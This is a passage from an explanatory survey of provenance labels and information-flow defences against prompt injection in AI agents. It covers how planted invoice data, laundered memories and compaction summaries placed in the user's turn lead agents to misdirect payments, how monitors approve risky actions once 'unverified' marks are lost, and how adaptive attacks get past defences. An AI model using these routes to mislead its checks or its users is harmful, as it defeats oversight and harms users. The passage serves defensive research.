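VitaBench task scores are the average share of each task's requirements that the agent met. PIPES had by far the lowest attack rates without a drop in average task scores. The small gains over no defence may be noise, since each AgentDyn group has only 20 tasks, so one task moves its score by five points. The attacks came from Gemma 4 31B, the weaker of the two models, and a stronger attacker might find more gaps. The benchmarks had no field contracts, so Kariyappa and colleagues built these from documentation and harmless sample values. They expect tool developers to publish such contracts.

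PIPES also doesn't check whether a claim is true. A false value passes if it suits its field, comes from the expected source and doesn't contradict anything more trusted. An intruder's invoice in Bob's mailbox meets all these conditions. Using fixed-format fields as reference values is also risky for payments. If an invoicing tool returned the account number as a number, PIPES could treat it as reliable even though an outsider had chosen it. The VitaBench attacks didn't test this because they used only free-text fields.

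### A claim that loses its warning

In other cases the label is correct at first but is later lost. In many systems, one model proposes an action, another summarises the proposal, and a third, the monitor, approves or refuses it. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu studied what happens when the monitor is still told that an action is "authorised" but is no longer told that this claim is unverified.

Hu wrote 16 safe actions and 40 risky ones that would be acceptable with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to company data. Eleven models acted as monitors and saw each action with four different notes. The table shows how often five of the models approved the risky actions.

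| Monitor | No claim of authorisation | Claim marked unverified | Claim without the mark | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first four monitors approved the actions almost as often without the mark as they did when the note described the authorisation as verified. The mark had no effect on Mistral-7B. Most of the eleven monitors are small and old, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much newer model, showed the largest change.

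The unmarked note also left out who had made the claim, so the comparison measures the effect of omitting both the claim's source and whether it had been checked. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-14B, a note that only attributed the claim to the requester led to 87% approval, against 16% for one that called it unverified, so recording who made a claim evidently does not replace recording whether anyone checked it.

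The mark can be lost without an attack. Summarising models lost its meaning in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and models that compress notes for later use lost it in 36% to 90%. When content went through both steps before reaching a monitor, the approval rate for risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%. The monitors also stopped refusing safe actions, so the mark had made them more cautious in general without helping them tell good requests from bad ones.

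A stronger summariser helped surprisingly little. It kept the wording in 98% of cases, up from 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorisation first and put the warning at the end, where it no longer clearly referred to the claim. Hu also told the monitors to reject unverified authorisation, which removed the effect in two Qwen models, strengthened it in a smaller one and made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many more safe actions. Hu concludes that the status should be structured data attached to the claim, but hasn't built such a system.

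### Memory that rewrites where a value came from

Long-term memory lets the same loss carry over between tasks. If the assistant's note about an invoice says "Ana pays Bob at this account", the note later looks like a record of Ana's own habits. Xu and colleagues call this "memory provenance laundering".

A low rate of successful attacks can hide how often outside content is mislabelled as trusted. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote memories from AgentDojo tasks, only 8.3% of attacks led to an unauthorised action, but 99% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. Those memories could still lead to unauthorised actions later, given a different request or a planner that follows instructions more readily.

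Their defence keeps each memory's origin in a separate record that the model can't write. For a claim q that rests on the observations o₁ to oₙ, it requires

authority(q) ≤ min{authority(o₁), …, authority(oₙ)}

The levels run from unknown and external, through trusted tools and the user's history, to explicit user confirmation and the system itself. External content may support a harmless lookup, but payments, messages and password changes require the user to confirm the specific target. Bob's account number would keep its external level regardless of the note's wording. In the main tests, the rule blocked every unauthorised high-risk action and allowed every legitimate one that the user had confirmed. This result is close to what the rule guarantees by design, provided that the records are correct.

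Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an item's authority without the consent of any trusted party. The attacker can do this through the agent's own summaries, through a trusted tool that repeats untrusted content, or through several untrusted items that appear to confirm one another. Louck's system, TMA-NM, assigns each item authority based on the channel it arrived through, and anything derived from several items gets the lowest authority among them. An untrusted value can support a consequential action only if two independent trusted parties confirm it or the user authorises that exact action.

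Louck compared it with other kinds of defence on eight models from six companies. "Laundered" in the table covers all three routes.

| Basis of the decision | Direct attacks succeeding | Laundered attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Whether the content looks suspicious | 0% | 68% |
| Record of which item came from which | 0% | 47% |
| Single-session labels that assume clean memory | 84% | 68% |
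| Origin fixed when the item is stored (TMA-NM) | 0% | 0% |

All five allowed every legitimate action that trusted parties had confirmed. The fourth row shows only that labels which last for one session can't protect a value stored in an earlier session. It isn't a result for CaMeL or FIDES themselves, because Louck implemented each kind of defence for the comparison.

### Summaries placed in the user's turn

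Some systems give the user's own words the most authority, so they depend on identifying those words correctly. During a long task, the conversation can outgrow what a model can read at once. The agent's software then compacts it by having a model summarise the earlier turns, and the agent continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a user message.

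This undermines systems that derive an agent's authority from the request. One of them, Progent, has a model turn the latest user message into a list of permitted tools and limits on their arguments. After a compaction, that message can be the summary, which may contain an outsider's text. Progent normally creates its list once per session, but Fei and colleagues had it make a new one for each request. The agent completed a second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed list and in 41 of 60 with a renewed one.

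In their most telling test, the user has already named the right payee:

1. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice contains a different account number, as plain data with no instruction.
3. The software compacts the conversation.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

Progent never permitted a payment to the account in the notice when it worked from the user's own words. When it worked from the summary, it permitted such a payment in 290 of 320 cases (91%) with GPT-4o writing the permission list, and in 59% with the newer GPT-5.5. An agent that acted on these permissions sent the money to the wrong account in 33 of 80 runs. The summaries were accurate and recorded both account numbers, but Progent treated everything in them as the user's request.

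The summarising models marked planted instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. But they rarely marked an account number that appeared as data, because genuine notices contain account numbers too.

Fei and colleagues prove that this difficulty affects any system that sees only text. Let p_L be the probability that the system permits a value when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p_A the probability when an attacker did. Let P_L and P_A be the corresponding probability distributions of the text that the system reads. Then

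p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine records, the distance is zero, and the system has to permit forged values exactly as often as genuine ones. A better model or prompt can't change this, which is a strong argument for keeping origin outside the text.

Their defence keeps the summary produced by compaction from Progent, though the agent can still read it. When a user message arrives, the software attaches a tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Compaction leaves the tagged messages unchanged. Before Progent reads them, a gate checks that they are authentic, complete and in the right order. If any check fails, the agent may not call any tools for that request.

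The table covers 40 AgentDojo runs under attack.

| Source of the permissions | What the agent reads | Attacks succeeding | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest request only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| User's tagged messages | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's tagged messages | The user's own text | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, before compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

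The one attack in the fourth row had also succeeded before compaction. Moving the summary out of the user's turn prevents the attacks and recovers half of the lost tasks, even without tags. In October 2026, OpenAI changed Codex's reviewer so that it attributes summaries to the assistant. The tags matter mainly when records pass through files that the agent can write. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle as OpenAI's change, and it accepted old user messages that somebody had copied into such a file, whereas their gate rejected them.

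Handoffs between agents create the same confusion. Fei and colleagues collected 78 sub-agent transcripts from Claude Code. In all of them, a parent agent had written the sub-agent's first request, but the software delivered it as a user message. They didn't measure attacks through this route.

The gate also leaves the payment to Bob undecided because Ana never stated an account number. The text-only limit still applies to any value that a user lets a document supply, unless the system can authenticate the document's source.

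### What the remedies cost and what gets past them

When a system treats everything as untrusted by default, most labelling mistakes cause delays. Xu and colleagues measured this by corrupting their own system's records. When they removed 20% of the provenance labels, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of the confirmed legitimate actions went through. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they gave 10% of the risky actions too low a risk level, 11.2% of attacks succeeded. These rates are close to the share of false records, which suggests that no later check catches the error.

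A strict default also needs a way to accept useful outside information. When Louck removed the rule that lets trusted parties confirm a value, no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The default also protects only what nobody has labelled, so it doesn't help Ana if a developer has marked her whole address book as trusted.

Labeling each field works for a shop listing, where the same party always fills in the same field, but the developer has to find out who that party is. It works badly for an address book, where Ana wrote the address in one entry and a stranger wrote it in the next, so each entry needs its own label. Even a label on each entry doesn't stop an author from making claims about somebody else's affairs, which is the problem PIPES addresses.

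A set of possible writers contains more information than a label of trusted or untrusted. If the entry for Bob lists only Ana as a writer, the assistant can use it freely. If it lists Ana and an unknown sender, the assistant can ask Ana about it. But the store has to identify its writers reliably and keep a history of edits. In a spreadsheet without such a history, everyone with access is a possible writer of every cell. An intruder in Bob's mailbox would appear in the set as Bob. Louck reduces authorship to a few levels, as do Xu and colleagues, so their results don't show how well full writer sets would work.

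Storing the label with the claim, but outside the text, protects the label from being lost later. Louck tested this with Mem0, a widely available memory system that rewrites what it stores. Half of the attacks succeeded in 96 runs without the labels, and none succeeded in 96 runs with them. The labels blocked no legitimate actions. Checking labels also takes little time, as Fei and colleagues' gate checks its tags in less than half a millisecond.

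But a stored label also preserves any initial mistake. Louck's guarantees depend on labels being correct when they are stored, and Louck argues that requiring two independent confirmations limits the damage from one compromised source. However, the published procedure requires confirmations only when a value derives from an untrusted item. The stranger's address from Ana's contacts counts as trusted, so the procedure would approve it without them. Asking Ana about every first message to a new address would close this gap, but would add one more question each time.

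A realistic test of the address-book failure would have to cover the complete chain of events, from the mail program creating the entry to the assistant sending the message. Wang and colleagues surveyed agent provenance and found that none of the benchmarks they catalogued evaluates such a chain in full.

The mail program can identify an entry's source when saving it, so it could easily record the source then. Existing address books often lack this record, so the assistant would have to treat their entries as untrusted until Ana confirmed each one.

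## What correct labels guarantee and how the guarantees have been tested

Even if every entry in Ana's address book and every field of every email has the right label, her assistant can still do harm when the software loses a label on the way to the gate or when the policy allows too much. Some researchers have tried to rule out lost labels with proofs, which cover every possible email instead of a list of test attacks. The value of such a proof depends on exactly what it shows an outsider can't do.

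### Noninterference

Noninterference is the strictest of the usual guarantees. It requires that if the inputs to two runs of a program differ only in ways an observer isn't supposed to notice, the observer sees the same results in both. For confidentiality, this means that changing a secret never changes anything public. For integrity, it means that changing untrusted data never changes a result labeled trusted.

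Write d₁ =_L d₂ if two states of the data agree on everything public, and let out(d) be the public results that the system produces from d. Noninterference then requires

out(d₁) = out(d₂) whenever d₁ =_L d₂

An agent can break this rule without copying a secret. Suppose Bob's invoice is for £900, and Ana tells her assistant to send Bob's email back to him as an acknowledgement if her balance covers the bill, and to do nothing otherwise.

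| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's balance (secret) | £5,000 | £50 |
| Bob's email | The same | The same |
| Assistant's action | Returns the email | None |
| What Bob sees | His own email | Nothing |

The message contains only text that Bob wrote, but the assistant's choice to send it reveals to him that Ana has at least £900.

### Explicit secrecy in FIDES

FIDES would allow this message under its permitted-flow policy. The email is in a variable with its own label, and Bob may read his own email. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for their design, called explicit secrecy. Let g be the function that describes what a particular sequence of steps does to the stored data. For every sequence that the agent can take, explicit secrecy requires

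g(d₁) =_L g(d₂) whenever d₁ =_L d₂

The definition applies the same steps to both states of the data. In run 1, the steps return Bob's email, and they would return the same email if the balance were £50. In run 2, the steps do nothing, whatever the balance is. Both sequences satisfy the condition, and the definition never compares them. If the steps had copied the balance into the message, the message would change with the balance and the condition would fail.

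Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference because it would essentially forbid any call with public effects after a call that may have read a secret. Under noninterference, Ana's assistant couldn't write to Bob about anything once it had checked her balance. Costa and colleagues point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, also give up noninterference. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out side channels such as timing.

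One acknowledgement reveals only one bit, which may be acceptable. But Bob could learn much more from a series of invoices for different amounts, because each acknowledgement or silence would narrow down Ana's balance.

### Labels in the LLMbda calculus

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of noninterference for every agent written in LLMbda, a small programming language. LLMbda programs can send a prompt to a model, run the response as code, work in a temporary copy of the conversation, or clear the conversation. A programmer can therefore use ordinary commands to separate a privileged model from a quarantined one.

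Each value has a label, and every step of execution passes labels on. The current point in the program also has a label, which records what influenced the decision to get there. Part of Ana's task could run like this:

1. The program makes a temporary copy of the conversation, clears it and sends Bob's email to the model there. The copy becomes untrusted.
2. The model returns the account number, which is untrusted too. If it returned code instead, the code would run under the untrusted label, and so would everything it computed.
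3. The program discards the copy, and the main conversation stays trusted.
4. The payment tool tests the account number's label and stops the program if the policy requires a trusted payee.

These rules also cover the implicit flows that Denning described. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL raises a variable's label only if the program assigns to it, so it misses a skipped assignment like the one in Denning's example. LLMbda's only changeable state is the conversation, and the interpreter stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation after branching on a secret.

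Garby and colleagues found two more gaps in CaMeL. When a policy check stops a program, ordinary Python code outside the tracked interpreter tries again. Whether the check stopped the program reveals one bit, so repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret. CaMeL also treats an untrusted value as trusted once the program inserts it into a string. Bob's account number could therefore lose its untrusted label when the program puts it in a sentence, even though the mail tool had labelled it correctly. CaMeL competes with Garby and colleagues' own design, but others can check these specific claims against the published code.

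### What the LLMbda theorem assumes

A model can give different responses to the same prompt, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ and ν be the distributions of visible results for two inputs that differ only in hidden parts. Their probabilities can add up to less than one, because some runs never finish or a policy check stops them. The theorem says that a single distribution ω exists, also with a total of at most one, such that

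μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every visible result

If both programs always finish, μ and ν must be equal. Otherwise, the difference between them has a limit:

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

Here Δ is half the sum of the differences in probability, and div is the probability that a run doesn't finish. If the assistant fails to finish 10% of the time with one balance and 30% with another, the distance is at most 0.2. The guarantee is called termination-insensitive because an observer may still learn something from whether the program finishes.

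Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. They also proved that the interpreter which calls the model follows the rules that the theorem describes. The theorem doesn't require the model to resist planted instructions, and it allows any response at all. It does rely on other conditions:

- Developers have to label sources correctly and put label checks in the sensitive tools. The interpreter treats an unlabelled value as trusted and public, so a forgotten label removes protection.
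- All data sources have to be part of the program. Garby and colleagues name this as a limitation, since a real mailbox or bank is outside it.
- The integrity guarantee covers only programs without endorsement. A separate theorem shows that endorsing a value can't leak a secret, but the endorsed value can still be wrong.

### How much the banking test says about labels

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent named Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks per task. Randori's model writes a plan, tries it on artificial data and then runs it on the simulated account. The plan may endorse values, but the model must choose which values to endorse before it receives any outside data.

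Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded over three repetitions with each of three models. The table gives results for the two models that also ran CaMeL. Its last column covers only the 47 task-attack pairs in which the plan could contain the tool calls the attacker needs.

| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks (GPT-5.2 / MiMo-v2.5) | Attacks resisted in the 47 harder pairs (GPT-5.2 / MiMo-v2.5) |
|---|---|---|
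| Randori | 75.0% / 64.6% | 139 of 141 / 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% / 70.8% | 141 of 141 / 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% / 37.5% | 134 of 134 / 141 of 141 |

In the other 97 pairs, the attacker needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task wouldn't normally contain, so writing the plan before reading anything usually defeats the attack, regardless of the labels. Even in the harder pairs, CaMeL with its policy checks off resisted nearly every attack. The benchmark therefore leaves very few attacks for label checks to stop, and Randori's near-perfect score is weak evidence that they work. The completion rates are also uncertain, with margins of roughly 20 percentage points or more, and some of the CaMeL runs under attack didn't finish.

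A plan written in advance can also give the data it reads too much control. One task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the checks off, CaMeL's model twice wrote a plan that allowed the file's contents to determine which tool to call, from among all the tools, and the attack succeeded.

Randori's two failures came from a similar task, in which the user tells the agent to make the payment that a file describes. The attacker had replaced the file, and the plan had endorsed its contents. Garby and colleagues think information-flow control can't prevent this except by refusing to use the file. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack, but its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. The same choice arises with Bob's invoice, because Ana also wants her assistant to pay what an outsider's document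 says.

### Relative integrity and the four invoices

Ana has no good compromise under noninterference, because a strict policy stops the assistant from paying an account given in an email, and the integrity theorem no longer applies if she uses endorsement. Relative integrity, which Dongol published in November 2026, allows the invoice to influence the payment but limits how. It uses the reference agent described earlier, which reads the invoice but never follows instructions in it.

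Dongol records each run τ as a sequence TE(τ) of trusted inputs and effects, in the order in which they occur. When Ana's assistant pays a genuine invoice, the sequence is

[Ana's request, pay(Bob, £900)]

The invoice is untrusted, so it doesn't appear. Let T(τ) be the trusted inputs alone. An agent has relative integrity if the following holds for any two of its runs τ₁ and τ₂:

if T(τ₁) = T(τ₂) and TE(τ₁) ≠ TE(τ₂), then the reference agent can produce both TE(τ₁) and TE(τ₂)

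If two runs have the same trusted inputs but different sequences of actions, something other than Ana's instructions caused the difference. The reference agent must be able to take the same actions for the same request, but it may read a different invoice. Dongol applies this test to an agent that obeys any text it finds in four invoices.

| Invoice | What the agent does | Could the reference agent do the same? | Verdict |
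|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pays Bob once | Yes, from the same invoice | Accepted |
| Contains text that changes the payee | Pays the intruder once | Yes, from an invoice with the intruder in the payee field | Accepted |
| Contains text that adds a payment | Pays Bob and the intruder | No, its plan makes one payment | Rejected |
| Contains text that adds a deletion | Pays Bob and deletes his email | No, its plan deletes nothing | Rejected |

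Dongol's proof for the last two invoices relies on counting calls. Relative integrity fails if the real agent makes more payments or deletions than the reference agent ever could.

The test also checks the order of events. Suppose the assistant would normally pay before Ana sends a trusted "cancel", but planted text delays the payment until after her message. The inputs and effects are the same in both cases, but a reference agent that respects cancellations can't pay after she cancels, so the test rejects the delayed run.

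Relative integrity therefore protects the plan, meaning which actions the agent takes, how often and in what order. It doesn't protect the values that the plan takes from untrusted content, so Ana's assistant could still pay the intruder even if it were proven to have relative integrity.

Dongol proposes putting checks on values in the plan itself. If the plan pays only accounts in Ana's contacts, the reference agent can't pay anyone else, so any payment redirected to an unlisted account breaks relative integrity. This works only if outsiders can't edit the contacts, and it gives Ana no way to pay a new supplier. It also doesn't prevent a second payment to someone in her contacts. Withdrawing the payment tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content would prevent that, but it would also block payment of Bob's genuine bill.

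The test doesn't catch misbehaviour that is unaffected by outside content. For example, a faulty assistant that paid somebody else as well as Bob, regardless of what the invoice said, would pass. The proofs also assume that the agent finalizes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, so they don't cover a planner that revises its plan as it goes.

Dongol also judged common defences by these definitions. Asking the user to approve the next use of a tool doesn't meet them, because planted text can make the model use that approval for a different call. Asking the user to approve one exact call does meet them, provided the model eventually stops following planted text. So if Ana has to approve a payment, her approval should cover one account and one amount.

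### Relative robustness

Relative integrity doesn't cover confidentiality. Its counterpart, relative security, requires that the agent can leak only what the reference agent can also leak. EchoLeak shows why both are necessary. In Dongol's model of that case, the agent normally includes images in its answers, so an answer with an image passes relative integrity. But the planted text makes the agent put the user's data in the image's web address. The reference agent wouldn't do this for the same email, so relative security fails.

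An agent can pass both tests and still be unsafe, because one run of the reference agent may reproduce the leak while a different run reproduces the effects. Relative robustness requires relative integrity, and it also requires the same reference runs to reproduce both a leak and its accompanying effects.

Suppose a support desk sends a customer's order details if a model judges that an email contains the right credential. An attacker's email persuades the model to accept it for every customer. Relative security holds, because an honest desk also confirms whether an email contains the credential. Relative integrity holds, because a real customer gets the same reply. But relative robustness fails, because no single email could obtain two customers' details from the reference agent unless their credentials were the same. The fix is to have the model extract the credential and ordinary code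 compare it with the right one. Ana's supplier check works the same way.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Most of the evidence that these designs work in practice comes from benchmarks with a fixed list of attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues objected in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL, FIDES, Progent, RTBAS and FORGE had been tested only on such benchmarks. RTBAS combines information-flow labels with judgements by a model, and FORGE checks actions against logical rules.

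Their worry comes from the history of defences inside the model, many of which had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. When Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of these defences with methods adapted to each one, most failed more than 90% of the time.

Newer tests show the same pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which don't use provenance labels, did well against fixed attacks on a small model, but that adaptive attacks succeeded against them in up to 50% of cases. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was application code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This supports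 checks outside the model, but the code checked the content of answers, not provenance labels.

The objection is a little too broad. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that Progent's own developers had tested part of it with adaptive attacks, and that AgentDyn had retested Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks. The tests of PACE and PIPES described earlier also let attackers keep trying after a failure. But Narisetty and colleagues are right that no standard adaptive test covers all of these designs.

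They propose one in which the attacker knows the policy and can try several approaches:

- adjusting the wording of an attack to the particular defence
- giving content a false origin wherever outsiders can influence the labels
- misleading the user who has to approve or endorse something
- looking for leaks through side channels

The test would measure how many attacks succeed, how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks for endorsement and how much the defence slows it down. The second and third approaches would cover the false contact entry and the convincing approval request described earlier.

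### The Progent trial

Narisetty and colleagues ran a small part of this test on Progent, the system of permission lists described earlier. Both the agent and the component that writes and updates Progent's permissions ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The researchers used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings. Their adaptive attack was designed to make the permission-writing model treat a harmful action as a normal part of the task.

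| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: attacks succeeding | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messages: attacks succeeding | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work: attacks succeeding | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average: attacks succeeding | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average: tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one on average, probably because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The office tasks don't measure how well Progent blocks attacks, because no attack on them succeeded even without it.

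In banking, the setting closest to Ana's, the adaptive attack did slightly better. Narisetty and colleagues describe the difference as within one standard deviation, but by their own figures (1.9% ± 0.7 and 3.7% ± 1.3) it is just outside. Each figure is an average over three repetitions of the same tasks, so the small deviations don't measure how much results would vary with other tasks or attacks.

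The researchers who ran the trial acknowledge most of these limits. They didn't try attacks optimised with access to the model's internals, or attacks that use only actions the agent is already allowed to take. The trial also isn't peer-reviewed, and it comes from a company that builds agent-security tools on the same principle. Most importantly for this subject, Progent doesn't track where values come from, so the trial can't show how labels hold up against an attacker who adapts.

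### Six reasons why defences fail

In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue instead that attackers in practice usually know little about their target and have limited computing power, so testing against attack templates is reasonable. EchoLeak is a counterexample, because its discoverers got past several safeguards in a commercial product. Ji and colleagues also built three adaptive attacks. One raised the success rate against particular defences up to fourfold, another raised it nearly fivefold, and the third exposed a previously unknown flaw in how one defence isolated malicious content.

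They trace failed defences to six root causes, listed on the left below. Correct labels would remove some of them but not others.

| Root cause | Effect of correct labels |
|---|---|
| Loose control over which tools the agent calls | Help if the policy checks the label on the decision |
| Loose control over the arguments | Help if the policy checks the label on each important argument |
| Incomplete isolation of malicious content | Help if the software tracks every route the content can take |
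| Wrong judgements by models that check for attacks | Avoid the problem if the gate doesn't rely on such a model |
| Policies that leave cases out | No help |
| Fine-tuned models that fail on unfamiliar attacks | Avoid the problem if security doesn't depend on the model's resistance |

The FIDES policy that ignored the payee's label is an example of loose control over arguments.

### What a proof can replace

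Supporters of provable designs can reply that a theorem gives assurance that no list of test attacks, fixed or adaptive, can give. The LLMbda theorem covers every possible response from the language model, including responses to attacks not yet invented. Dongol's proofs cover every choice of which planted text the language model obeys, within the kinds of influence that each model of an agent allows.

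This is a good reply for the flows, labels and policies that the theorem describes, but an attacker will look for something it leaves out. Garby and colleagues found such gaps in CaMeL's retry loop and its handling of strings. How to label a newly arrived value is another gap, and Narisetty and colleagues say none of the systems they surveyed specifies this well enough.

Adaptive tests are therefore still useful for a system with a proof, mainly to find out whether the software and its surroundings meet the proof's assumptions. A tester could let the attacker write to Ana's mailbox, calendar and address book for a week before the task begins, then check every label that reaches the gate.

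Even if every label were correct, the attacker could still use an action that Ana had authorised. Narisetty and colleagues leave such attacks for a later study. Dongol's second invoice shows that one can succeed without violating a proven guarantee.
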